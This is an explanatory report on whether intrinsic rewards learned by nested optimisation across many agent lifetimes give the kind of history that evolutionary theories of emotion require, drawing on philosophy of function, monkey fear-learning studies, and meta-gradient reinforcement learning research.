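# Do rewards and learning rules discovered by nested optimisation have the kind of history that emotion requires?

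## What does it mean to say that an emotion needs a history?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. In most systems, an engineer writes the function that assigns reward and chooses the procedure by which the program learns from it. In some systems, a second, slower optimisation process shapes the reward function or the learning procedure, while a long succession of short-lived learners train under it and are then discarded. This loosely resembles evolution, in that changes accumulate slowly over many individuals that each learn quickly and then lose what they learned.

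The resemblance matters to the theory of emotion because several influential accounts hold that a state is an emotion only if it, or the type it belongs to, has the right kind of history, usually one of natural selection. This claim is the history requirement. Taken at face value, it would settle whether a machine can have emotions without any examination of the machine's internal workings.

Suppose a simulated forager moves around a small room where most objects raise its score and one kind lowers it. After long training, a quantity inside the program rises whenever the harmful kind is near. As it rises, the forager leaves its route, passes up points it would otherwise have collected, and moves away before touching anything. If an experimenter holds the quantity at zero, the forager runs into the harmful objects. Someone who knew only this could reasonably wonder whether the quantity is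 a crude sort of fear. Under the history requirement, there is a reason to say no however the quantity behaves, because the forager did not evolve and has no ancestors that survived by avoiding such objects. Whether that is a good reason depends on what kind of past an emotion needs and why, and theorists who accept the requirement disagree about both.

### Evolutionary definitions of emotion

Cosmides and Tooby (2000) give an evolutionary account of emotion in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*. They argue that the mind contains many specialised programs, some of which interfere with each other. For example, a program for falling asleep and one for escaping a lion cannot run at the same time. The mind therefore needs higher-level programs that switch whole groups of others on and off together, and on their account these programs are the emotions.

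Cosmides and Tooby use the example of fear of being stalked at night. When cues suggest a predator, a person needs less evidence to hear a threat, so they catch more real footsteps but also have more false alarms. Hunger and pain recede. A familiar path now seems dangerous, and a hallway closet looks like a hiding place. The person tries to remember where that climbable tree was. Their heart rate goes up or down, depending on whether the situation calls for running or keeping still. Fear is all of these changes together. Cosmides and Tooby don't use conscious feeling as the test of whether someone is afraid, since people sometimes act afraid while sincerely denying that they are. The requirement that an emotion have a history is likewise separate from the question of whether a machine feels anything.

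On their account, selection explains why this configuration exists. An emotion can evolve in response to a situation only if the situation recurred in ancestral life, had a reliable structure and recognisable cues, required the programs to act together, and made mistakes seriously harmful. Over many generations, individuals whose programs responded well to being stalked left more descendants. The resulting program produces the response that worked best on average in ancestral conditions, so it can fail in any particular case.

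Nesse and Ellsworth (2009), in *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders*, write that an evolutionary approach defines emotions "in terms of how they came to exist". On this view, emotions are modes of functioning that natural selection shaped to coordinate body, thought, motivation, behaviour and feeling in situations that recurred over evolutionary time. They argue that one emotion serves many functions and many emotions serve the same function, so fear differs from anger in the kind of situation where it was advantageous. Because these situations overlap, the boundaries between emotions are not sharp. Emotion Researcher's *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research* also recommends asking how emotions came to exist instead of what they are, partly because this avoids old disputes about whether emotions form natural categories.

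The philosopher Paul Griffiths also appeals to the past, but to common descent. His account covers affect programs, the coordinated facial, bodily and behavioural responses that go with surprise, anger, fear, sadness, joy and disgust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* classes it as historical but not adaptationist, because he groups these responses by shared ancestry, whatever selection favoured them for. A human arm and a whale's fin are the same trait in this sense, since both derive from one ancestral limb. A chimpanzee's threat display looks little like human anger, yet the same muscles move in a corresponding order. Griffiths does not claim that affect programs cover everything people call emotion. According to *Emotions and Natural Kinds*, he sets envy, jealousy, moral indignation and resentment apart as more cognitively complex, and Griffiths (2002), in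 *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, argues that the everyday category is too mixed for a single science to cover.

If fear is a trait that runs in a family of species, the forager lacks it because it is outside the family, and no improvement in training could change that. This exclusion is fairly mild, because classifying fear by descent still allows a creature of wholly separate origin to have a state that does what fear does. Birds and insects both have wings, though they did not inherit them from a common winged ancestor. The argument from selection is more threatening.

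### The argument that trained systems have no emotions

Put together, the selectionist definitions yield a short argument:

1. What makes a state an emotion is the job for which natural selection shaped it.
2. Natural selection did not shape the internal states of trained agents.
3. So no internal state of a trained agent is an emotion.

This conclusion about machines follows from a strict reading of the psychologists' definitions, but neither pair draws it, and both premises can be disputed.

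Cosmides and Tooby also describe each emotion as a mode of operation of the whole mind, which they offer as a computational definition. One could accept that definition and treat selection only as the explanation of how minds came to operate that way. A machine that operated in the same mode would then be in the same emotional state, whatever its origins. On the other reading, selection is part of what makes a state an emotion. Biologists studying animals don't have to choose between these readings, because selection, Cosmides and Tooby write, is "the only force in nature that can build functional organization into organisms", so any intricate, well-fitted response in an animal has an evolutionary origin. A trained program could have the organisation without that origin, and a definition written for animals does not by itself settle which of the two an emotion requires.

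The strict reading also causes trouble for human emotions. Psychological traits leave no fossils, and the *Theories of Emotion* entry points out how hard it is to show that any particular emotion is an adaptation. A trait can be useful without being an adaptation. Darwin noticed that the open sutures in a newborn mammal's skull help it through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have them too, so the sutures did not arise to help with birth. If some familiar human emotion turned out to have a similar past, premise 1 would imply that it is not an emotion, which seems wrong. Some philosophers drop the requirement altogether, arguing that an exact copy of a frightened person, assembled by chance a moment ago, would be frightened too.

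The weak point of premise 2 is the word "natural". The forager did not evolve, but its warning signal has a past, and the signal may well exist because of what it did during that past. Whether such a past counts depends on what selection was contributing, and the best-developed answer to that comes from the philosophy of biology.

### Proper function and malfunction

Biologists routinely explain a trait by one of its effects, as when they say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. This is puzzling because an effect comes after its cause and so cannot produce it. The selected-effects theory of function solves the puzzle by appealing to the effects the trait had in the past. Garson, a philosopher who defends a version of the theory, uses the zebra as an example. Some zebras in the past had stripes and others did not. Tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped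 zebras were bitten less and left more offspring, and stripes became common. Deterring flies is therefore the proper function of stripes, the thing they are supposed to do. Stripes also make zebras easy to photograph, but that is a side effect because it played no part in their spread. Garson notes that this history explains why stripes are common among zebras, while development explains why a particular zebra has them.

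The main attraction of the selected-effects theory is that it explains how a trait can fail to perform its function. Suppose a zebra is born with stripes too faint to deter flies. On this theory, the stripes have the same function as any other zebra's, because a trait gets its function from its history, even when its present condition stops it from working. A heart in arrest likewise still has the function of pumping. If function were whatever a trait currently does, the faint stripes would have no function and so could not be malfunctioning. Garson thinks that much of medicine would be incoherent if parts lost their functions when they failed, because medicine is largely a study of parts that fail to do what they should. Malfunction is harder to explain on rival theories, which locate function elsewhere, for instance in what a part now contributes to the system around it.

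Fear shows the same pattern. Nesse and Ellsworth remark that a rabbit with no fear of foxes has an often fatal anxiety disorder, a remark that makes sense only if rabbits are supposed to fear foxes. They also show that success rate can be a very poor guide to whether a system is working. Suppose an animal uses 200 kilocalories in a needless panic but loses 200,000 on average if it fails to panic at a real predator. Panicking then saves energy on average whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false even though the mechanism is working perfectly. A single alarm or a short run of them therefore can't show whether the system is healthy. To judge that, we need to know what the system had to achieve over the long run.

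Now suppose the forager's warning signal also rises near a harmless blue tile. If the signal has a proper function, such as keeping the forager away from harm, we can ask whether this response is a malfunction or an acceptable false alarm. If it has no proper function, the response may annoy the engineer, but nothing has gone wrong with the signal itself. Emotions can plainly go wrong, as phobias do. A theorist who thinks this is essential to emotions has a reason to require a history, and that reason does not obviously depend on the history being biological.

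### What monkeys inherit and what they learn

Two kinds of past affect any animal's emotions. Phylogeny is the evolutionary history of a lineage, and ontogeny is the development and learning of one individual. Rhesus monkeys' fear of snakes depends on both.

Wild-reared monkeys are typically terrified of snakes. Most laboratory-reared monkeys are not, but they acquire an intense fear within a few sessions of watching a wild-reared monkey panic at a snake, so the individual has to learn the fear. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) tested whether monkeys could learn to fear anything at all in this way.

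A fair test is hard to arrange because an observer's fear closely tracks the intensity of the fear it watches, and monkeys don't panic at flowers. Cook and Mineka solved this by editing video. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the snake on the tape with a smaller toy snake in one version and artificial flowers in the other. The monkeys' reactions were therefore identical in both versions. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched the tapes over twelve sessions, some seeing panic at snakes and the others panic at flowers. Both tapes also showed the filmed monkeys calmly reaching over wooden blocks.

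Before and after the tapes, the experimenters put food on the far side of an open box that held a toy snake, a flower or a block. They timed how long each observer took to reach across, up to a limit of 60 seconds, and counted signs of disturbance such as retreating, clutching the cage or grimacing. At first every group reached quickly and calmly. After the tapes, the monkeys that had watched panic at snakes hesitated far longer over toy snakes than over blocks and showed more disturbance. The monkeys that had watched panic at flowers reached over flowers as readily as before. In a second experiment with twenty monkeys, each observer saw both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, one paired with panic and the other with calm. The monkeys learned to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit.

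The design rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. The monkeys had never encountered snakes or flowers, so earlier experience with either could not have biased them. Monkeys can also learn about flowers. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of footage, monkeys learned about flowers roughly as fast as about snakes when the images signalled food, so the bias is specific to fear. Cook and Mineka are cautious about the monkeys' failure to learn to fear flowers, since failing in twelve sessions does not prove that a monkey could never learn to do so.

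The usual explanation is the psychologist Martin Seligman's preparedness hypothesis. It holds that ancestors that quickly learned to fear certain dangers had more offspring than those that learned slowly, and that their descendants inherited this readiness to learn. The experiments establish the readiness, and its evolutionary origin is an inference from them, though it is hard to see where else a laboratory monkey would have got it. The monkey inherits a tendency to learn some fears, such as a fear of snakes, more easily than others, but it still needs experience to acquire them.

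### Three versions of the history requirement

"An emotion needs a history" can mean at least three things, and the argument about trained systems differs under each. The division into three is original to this report. The theorists named below hold something like each version, though they were often writing about function or fear and not considering machines.

On the strict version, a state is an emotion only if natural selection among reproducing organisms shaped it. Nesse and Ellsworth come closest to saying this outright, and Cosmides and Tooby's definitions fit it if they are read as making origin essential. The closest view in the philosophy of function is the traditional selected-effects theory, which limits functions to things that reproduce or get copied and so form lineages in which one variant can spread at the expense of another. But that theory also accepts selection processes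 comparable to natural selection, which something other than an organism might conceivably undergo. The strict version excludes the forager, however it was trained.

The liberal version requires only that some process kept the state because of what the state did. Garson defends a theory of function of this kind, on which an activity of a trait is its function if the activity caused the trait to be copied more than its rivals, or to be retained where they were lost. Neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. An infant who finds that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a soft one will keep the piercing cry. In Garson's view, both cases create new functions within a single life. His central argument is that people accept the traditional theory, which recognises only copying, because it explains why traits exist and how they can malfunction. Selective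 retention explains both as well, so he considers the restriction to copying arbitrary. To avoid giving functions to hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach, he places conditions on what counts as a population.

Garson's subject is function, and the step from "this signal has a function" to "this signal is an emotion" needs a further argument. If one grants that step, the liberal version implies that ordinary training might be history enough. If trial and error preserved the forager's warning signal because it kept the forager out of harm, the signal could satisfy the requirement without any slow outer process.

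On the structural version, an emotion needs a history of a particular shape, in which the creature that has the emotion learns quickly within its own life under terms that a slower, inherited layer has set. The monkeys are the model case. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, generalise from such findings to an evolved module for fear and fear learning. The module responds preferentially to things that threatened our ancestors, works automatically with little conscious control, and has its own neural circuitry centred on the amygdala.

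Cosmides and Tooby give a reason why the slow layer might matter. No individual can detect some regularities. The harm of mating with a close relative, for example, is a statistical difference across many births, so nobody could learn of it from personal experience and adjust their desires to suit. Selection can still act on it, because many designs arise over many generations and those that happen to fit persist. On their account, this is how people came to feel disgust at sex with someone they grew up beside. The inherited layer thus fits the learner's motives to facts that the learner could never have discovered. None of these psychologists makes the two-layer arrangement a condition on being an emotion, so the structural version extrapolates from their work. One could also object that it describes an architecture and not a history, since an engineer could write the slow layer by hand.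 To remain a history requirement, it must include the condition that the slow layer itself came from a process that ran across many learners' lives.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Whether any machine meets the liberal or the structural version depends on how its training works, which the following terms help describe. An agent is the program that acts, like the forager. At each moment it receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action. Its policy is the function it uses to choose, which maps observations to actions or to probabilities of actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour is set by numbers called the agent parameters, written θ.

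After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one visit to the room. The return is the total reward from some point onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a point received ten steps after the first step is worth about a third of a point now. The agent aims for a policy with a high average return.

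Learning means changing θ, and the standard way to change it is a gradient step. Write J(θ) for the average return that the policy earns with parameters θ. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a tiny change to θ would raise J fastest. A gradient step moves a short distance that way,

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ),

where α sets the size of the step. The agent cannot compute the gradient exactly, so it estimates it from its own recent experience, and the estimate is noisy. The update rule is the whole procedure that turns experience into changes of θ. Thousands or millions of such steps, each slightly favouring whatever went better than expected, make up the training.

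A lifetime is one agent's training from a fresh start to its reset, and it usually contains many episodes. Everything that happens to θ within a lifetime is the inner loop. Ordinarily, an engineer fixes the reward function and the update rule beforehand, and there is no other loop. In a nested system, a second set of numbers, the meta-parameters η, determines part of what the engineer would have fixed. They may define the update rule or an intrinsic reward, which is a signal other than the task's own score that the agent learns from. The task's own score, the points in the forager's room, is the extrinsic reward.

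The outer loop slowly changes η, usually to increase the lifetime return, which is the extrinsic reward an agent collects over its whole lifetime, including the early part when it has learned very little. Each new agent begins with fresh parameters θ, while η carries over. If the forager's warning signal exists only in θ, it disappears at the reset and the next forager has to learn it again, but if η produces the signal, the next forager has it from its first step in the room.

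## How can a reward function be learned across many lifetimes?

Finding a good η requires a way to compare reward functions. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed judging a reward function by how well agents that learn from it perform on the designer's measure. This test can favour a very different reward function from the one that most faithfully expresses what the designer wants.

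### The optimal reward problem

The formal version has five ingredients. A is an agent, including its learning procedure and all its limitations. R is the set of reward functions that A could use, and P is a probability distribution over the environments it might face. A history h records everything A observes and does in one lifetime. A fitness function F turns each history into a single number. The optimal reward function is then

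r* = arg max (r in R) of the average of F(h), where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩.

The notation ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for agent A living in environment E and learning from reward r. To evaluate one r, we draw an environment, let a new agent learn in it for a lifetime, and score the life. We repeat this many times and average the scores. The optimal r has the highest average.

The word "fitness" comes from biology, but F can be any score. In the experiments it is a count of food, and no agent reproduces. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, add that the definition does not assume a specific evolutionary process. It specifies what a good reward function is but not how to find one, so a researcher who guessed r* at the first attempt would have an optimal reward with no history.

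R always includes a fitness-based reward function, which gives reward exactly when fitness rises. The best reward function in R therefore cannot do worse than the fitness-based one. The experiments tested whether it can do better, and why. Singh and colleagues expected the outer search over reward functions to pick up what stays the same across environments, and each agent's own learning, nested within it, to pick up what is peculiar to that agent's environment.

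### Three experiments with exhaustive search

In the first experiment, agents lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner held food and another held water, and these corners changed only between lives. Eating ended hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one to fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward to expect from each action in each situation.

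Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, and tried 3,240 ways of assigning values to the four combinations. The best assigned −0.05 to being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Some reward functions kept agents from being thirsty far more of the time, but those agents drank so much that they ate too little. Each agent still had to learn where the food and water were, and the successful ones walked back and forth between them.

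In the second experiment, the food was in two boxes, which stood in two of the four corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat it immediately. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing the agent did in that half could raise its fitness.

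After trying about 54,000 reward functions, Singh and colleagues found that the best ones in both conditions gave more reward for being hungry beside a half-open box than for being hungry otherwise. Agents with such a reward spent the first half of their lives, when the boxes were empty, opening them, and when food arrived they started eating at close to their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn that boxes mattered only once food arrived. Agents with the best reward also settled into running between the boxes, which is worthwhile because the trip usually takes less time than a box takes to close, while the others mostly waited by one box.

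The third experiment used a different kind of agent, a simulated bird that built a model of its world from experience and at every step chose the best action according to that model. The bird lived in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. It could see the worm only when standing on it. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The model wrongly treated the bird's current observation as all there was to know, so it predicted worms wherever the bird had eaten before.

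The reward was a weighted sum of two terms. The first was 1 when the bird had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so it favoured doing things the bird had not done recently. Over lives of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 sampled environments, the results were:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on not having done it recently | Worms eaten |
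|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The best reward function gave most of its weight to something that never fed the bird directly.

These results are limited evidence of discovery because the researchers chose the features on which rewards could depend. They included the recency term because they expected systematic exploration to help. The search found how much weight to give the term but could not have invented it.

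### Why the best reward was not fitness itself

In each experiment the best reward compensated for something the agent could not do. In the box experiment, lives were too short for the agent to learn the best behaviour from fitness alone. Singh and colleagues concede that a simple fitness-based reward would be sufficient given enough time in a stable environment and a learning method that eventually finds the best policy. But fitness accumulates over the whole life, so an agent that learns slowly loses food that it never recovers. Adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, yet agents that received a slightly negative reward while hungry did much better than agents that received zero. This is probably because the agents' initial estimates were close to zero, so anything they had not yet tried looked better than what they knew, and they explored.

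A longer life would not have helped the foraging bird, because its model was wrong and the best plan under a wrong model can be to stay stuck. The reward had to change which behaviour counted as best. Optimal rewards can do this, unlike shaping rewards, an older technique in which an engineer adds hints that speed up learning but provably leave the best policy unchanged. The effect of these hints fades as learning proceeds, and they cannot help an agent whose best policy is itself bad.

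Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make the same argument about people. A creature that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do best by trying to maximise its number of descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex. Cosmides and Tooby make a similar point about incest.

### From exhaustive search to gradients

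Exhaustive search does not scale. Testing 54,000 reward functions in 200 sampled environments each takes 10.8 million lifetimes for a single setting of the agent's learning parameters. Those reward functions had only seven adjustable values, while a neural network has thousands or millions, too many to try every combination.

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) replaced the search with gradient steps on the reward itself. The agent plans rather than learning a policy. At each moment it looks a fixed number of steps ahead in a model of the world, adds up the rewards it would collect, and is more likely to choose actions with higher totals. The totals depend smoothly on the reward parameters, so one can calculate how a small change in a parameter would alter the probability of each action. Combining this with an ordinary estimate of how the action probabilities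 affect the designer's return gives a direction in which to adjust the reward. The procedure adjusts the reward while a single agent is running, and Sorg and colleagues proved that it settles at a stable point under certain assumptions.

They also proved that a flexible enough reward function can compensate for an arbitrarily bad model, because for any policy there is some reward that makes the planner follow it. This fits the example of the bird with the misleading model. It also shows how little a reward can differ from a policy. When the agent looks zero steps ahead, the reward for an action is the agent's score for choosing it, so improving the reward is the same as improving the behaviour.

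The harder case is an agent that learns, since its reward then affects its behaviour only by changing θ. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, solved this for a single lifetime and a single task. The policy climbs the gradient of the extrinsic reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward, while η climbs the gradient of the extrinsic reward alone. Because η cannot affect performance except through the updated parameters θ′, the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

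∇_η J^ex = ∇_θ′ J^ex · ∇_η θ′.

The first factor is how the extrinsic return J^ex changes with the agent's new parameters. The second is how those parameters would have differed if the reward had been slightly different. Strictly, measuring the first factor requires a new episode with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by reusing the old episode and reweighting each action by how much more or less likely the new policy made it.

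They tested the method on 15 Atari video games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each. It scored higher than the same agent without intrinsic rewards on all 15, and by more than ten per cent on nine. The margin probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat, because they tried a range of settings for the intrinsic reward on each game and reported the best, while the plain agent kept its default settings. They also tested the method, without this tuning, on five simulated bodies that learn to move and receive their accumulated extrinsic reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward helped on four and hurt on the fifth, a four-legged body called Ant.

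In a harder test on the same five bodies, the policy learned only from the intrinsic reward. Compared with learning from both signals, it did about as well on three bodies, worse on one and better on one. By then η evidently contained much of the information the agent needed for the task. But η and θ had been learned together in one agent, and no other agent learned from that reward. A reward function that passes from one learner to the next has to be trained over many lifetimes.

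### The 2020 algorithm

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, returned to Singh's original problem, with gradients in place of exhaustive search. They look for the η that gives the highest lifetime return, averaged over randomly drawn tasks and randomly initialised agents. Here the reward function is a recurrent neural network, meaning one that carries a memory from step to step. It reads the whole history of the agent's life, including the extrinsic rewards and the points where episodes ended, and outputs one number at each step. Training goes as follows:

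1. Draw a task at random and give a new agent random parameters θ.
2. Let the agent act for a few steps, between 4 and 16 depending on the task, while the reward network assigns an intrinsic reward to each step.
3. Take a gradient step on θ to increase the intrinsic return. The extrinsic reward plays no direct part in this step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the agent has made N updates. Zheng and colleagues used N = 5.
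5. Adjust η in the direction that would have made the extrinsic return higher, and go back to step 2 with the same agent, now under the slightly altered reward.
6. When the lifetime ends, discard θ, keep η, and start again from step 1.

The agent maximises intrinsic reward within one episode, discounting by 0.9 per step, while the outer loop adjusts the reward function to maximise extrinsic reward over the whole lifetime, discounting by 0.99. Lifetimes ranged from 50 to 5,000 episodes. To reduce noise, Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and averaged their meta-gradients. They updated η 200,000 times, and many of those updates happened in the middle of agents' lifetimes. In the task with the shortest lifetimes, an agent could go through about 25 changes to its reward function.

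Step 5 is the difficult one. Zheng and colleagues derive its gradient by treating a learning agent as one large policy. At time t the agent's action depends on its whole history, because that history, together with η, has determined its current parameters θ_t. The environment's own behaviour does not depend on η, so the standard result for policy gradients applies to the lifetime as though it were a single long episode. The chain rule then gives

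∇_η J(η) = average of [ G_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · ∇_η θ_t ].

G_t is the extrinsic return over the rest of the life. The middle term is the direction in which to move the agent's parameters to make the action it just took more likely. The last term is how those parameters would shift if η changed. So if an action is followed by a high return, η moves towards values that would have made the agent more likely to take it.

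The last term is expensive. Each update to θ starts from the result of the one before, so the effect of η accumulates:

∇_η θ_k = ∇_η θ_{k−1} + α · (change in the k-th gradient step when η changes).

That change has two parts, because altering η alters both the rewards used in the step and the parameters from which the step begins. Calculating the second part requires second derivatives, and a lifetime can contain thousands of updates. Zheng and colleagues therefore trace the effect of η back through only N updates and ignore any earlier influence it had on the agent.

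Stopping early would cause another problem if the outer loop counted only the rewards from those few updates. Suppose an agent tries an object of unknown value and loses a point. Over the next few steps this looks like a mistake, but over the whole life it may be the most useful thing the agent did, because it now knows to avoid that object. To account for this, Zheng and colleagues train a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V_φ, to predict how much extrinsic reward the agent will collect in the rest of its life. The outer loop then uses

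G_t ≈ r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1}r_{t+n} + γⁿV_φ(history up to t + n),

which adds the rewards from the next n steps to a prediction for everything after them. The network learns by moving each prediction towards this sum. Truncation still limits how far back the outer loop can trace the influence of η, but the value function lets it look ahead to the end of the life.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced the lifetime return with the return from a single episode, results got worse on the three tasks where agents had to explore across episodes. Results also got worse when they gave the reward network only the current step instead of the agent's history.

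### One update by hand

A small example shows how the meta-gradient works. An agent chooses between two actions, A and B. A gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and an intrinsic reward of η, while B gives 0 for both. The agent has a single parameter θ and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the logistic function. Let θ = 0, so that p = 0.5, and let η = 0.5 and both step sizes equal 1. The agent makes only one choice, so there are no later rewards to predict. The calculation uses exact averages, whereas the real algorithm relies on samples.

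The agent's average intrinsic reward is ηp. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here, so the inner step is

θ′ = 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

The probability of choosing A rises from 0.5 to p′ = 0.531. Nothing in this step used the extrinsic reward.

Now the outer step. The average extrinsic reward after the update is p′, and the chain rule gives

dp′/dη = dp′/dθ′ × dθ′/dη.

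The first factor is p′(1 − p′) = 0.531 × 0.469 ≈ 0.249. The second is 0.25, because θ′ = 0.25η. Their product, the meta-gradient, is about 0.0623, so η rises from 0.5 to about 0.562. If this agent dies and a new one starts at θ = 0, inheriting only the slightly better reward, its first step will raise θ to 0.141 instead of 0.125, and it will choose A with probability 0.535 instead of 0.531.

If η had started at −0.5, the reward would have misled the agent into preferring B. The meta-gradient would still have been 0.0623, so the outer loop would have moved η in the right direction by the same amount as before, to −0.438.

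Truncation can discard part of η's influence. Using the same numbers, suppose the agent takes two inner steps before η changes, so that θ goes from 0 to 0.125 and then to about 0.250. Tracing the influence of η through both steps gives a meta-gradient of about 0.122. If we cut the chain by treating 0.125 as a constant, only the second step counts and we get about 0.061, half as much. The direction is still right in this case, but in a long life the last few updates may not point the same way as all of them together.

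In this example η would rise forever, because a larger reward for A always makes the agent learn faster. Zheng and colleagues prevent this by passing the network's output through an arctan function, which keeps every reward within fixed limits.

### Later methods

Researchers have since tried to make the outer step more efficient and more general. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) starts from an update much like the 2018 one and simplifies its two factors until it no longer depends on how the agent learns, so it can train rewards for agents that do not use policy gradients. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) analyses mathematically how much experience is needed to solve the nested problem, with reward parameters on the upper level and policy parameters on the lower. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping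 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies the 2010 and 2018 methods together with more recent two-level ones. According to that paper, one of the recent methods, which learns how much weight to give an engineer's hints, has no theorem guaranteeing that the best policy stays the same. An engineer may well want that guarantee, but the foraging bird ate well only because its reward changed the best policy.

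Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, learn a reward function without a meta-gradient. They treat the reward function as an agent. It observes the history of the learner's life, its actions are the intrinsic rewards that the learner receives, and its own reward is the learner's extrinsic return. They train it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, so they don't have to calculate how an intrinsic reward changes the learner's parameters. The learner's updates are part of the reward agent's environment, and the agent learns by trial and error which intrinsic rewards lead to high extrinsic return over the learner's life.

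A meta-gradient takes into account exactly how rewards change the learner, so it can be less noisy than a black-box estimate. The black-box method needs no second derivatives, and its memory and computing requirements do not grow with the complexity of the learner's updates. It also works when the learner uses the reward signal in a way that can't be differentiated. Pappalardo and colleagues have not yet compared the two approaches directly.

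They tested theirs on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button, with the goal or the object in a different place each time. A lifetime was only 4,000 steps, or eight attempts. During the outer training, the reward agent's objective used a detailed score that an engineer had designed. In the tests, the reward network received only a sparse signal of success or failure. Learners trained on its rewards succeeded more often than learners trained directly on the detailed score, and learners trained on the sparse signal made little or no progress. The results held on 50 new placements of each task, but they come from only three training runs of the reward network per benchmark.

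Pappalardo and colleagues trained the network on ten kinds of task, such as opening a window and sweeping a puck off a table, and tested it on five new kinds, such as pulling a lever. On the new kinds, the learned rewards still improved learners that started from random behaviour, but the learners' success rates were considerably lower than on the training tasks.

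## What have learned intrinsic rewards come to encode?

Success rates can show that a learned reward helps, but not which behaviour it rewards. Zheng and colleagues could examine this in 2020 because their grid worlds were small enough to plot the learned reward alongside what the agent was doing.

In all four worlds, the agent moves up, down, left or right. For each world, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward function over many lifetimes, gave it to new agents with random parameters, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Some comparison agents learned from the extrinsic reward alone, and others also received a hand-designed exploration bonus. The count-based bonus is larger for places the agent has visited less often, and the ICM bonus rewards outcomes that a model inside the agent failed to predict. The comparison agents use nothing learned in earlier lifetimes, while the learned reward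 was trained over thousands of them. Better performance with the learned reward would therefore show that a reward function can hold useful knowledge, but not that training one is an efficient way to solve the task.

### Four grid worlds

Empty Rooms has four rooms and one rewarding square, the goal, which the agent cannot see. The goal's position varies between lives but stays the same for all 200 episodes of a life. Each episode starts in the middle of the top-left room and ends when the agent steps on the goal or after 100 steps. The agent therefore needs to find the goal once and then keep returning to it.

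Until the agent found the goal, the learned reward favoured squares the agent had not visited. Afterwards, it favoured going straight back to the goal. Agents learned faster from it than from the extrinsic reward or the count-based bonus. The count-based and ICM bonuses also produced exploration, but they kept rewarding it after the agent had found the goal, which got in the way of returning there. The learned reward could stop rewarding exploration at that point because every life in its training had exactly one goal.

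In Random ABC, a room of 5 × 5 squares contains three objects, A, B and C. An episode ends when the agent touches an object or after 10 steps. Each object's value stays fixed for the 50 episodes of a life. A's value is between −1 and 1, B's is between −0.5 and 0, and C's is between 0 and 0.5. B is therefore never worth touching, C is safe, and A is risky, with an average value of zero.

Trying A is still worth the risk, because an agent that knows the values of both A and C can return to the better one. C gives an average reward of 0.25 per episode, while the better of the two gives about 0.40. Over 50 episodes, an agent that tries each once and then keeps to the better one earns about 19 points on average, against 12.5 for an agent that always goes to C. If only one episode counted, there would be no reason to try A.

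Zheng and colleagues programmed this strategy by hand as a benchmark, and agents with the learned reward performed almost as well. They also plotted the reward in a life where A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. In the first episode, it encouraged the agent to try A. In the second, it favoured C if the agent had visited A, and A if the agent had visited C. Once the agent had tried both, the reward favoured A, the better of the two. Visits to B earned a negative reward throughout.

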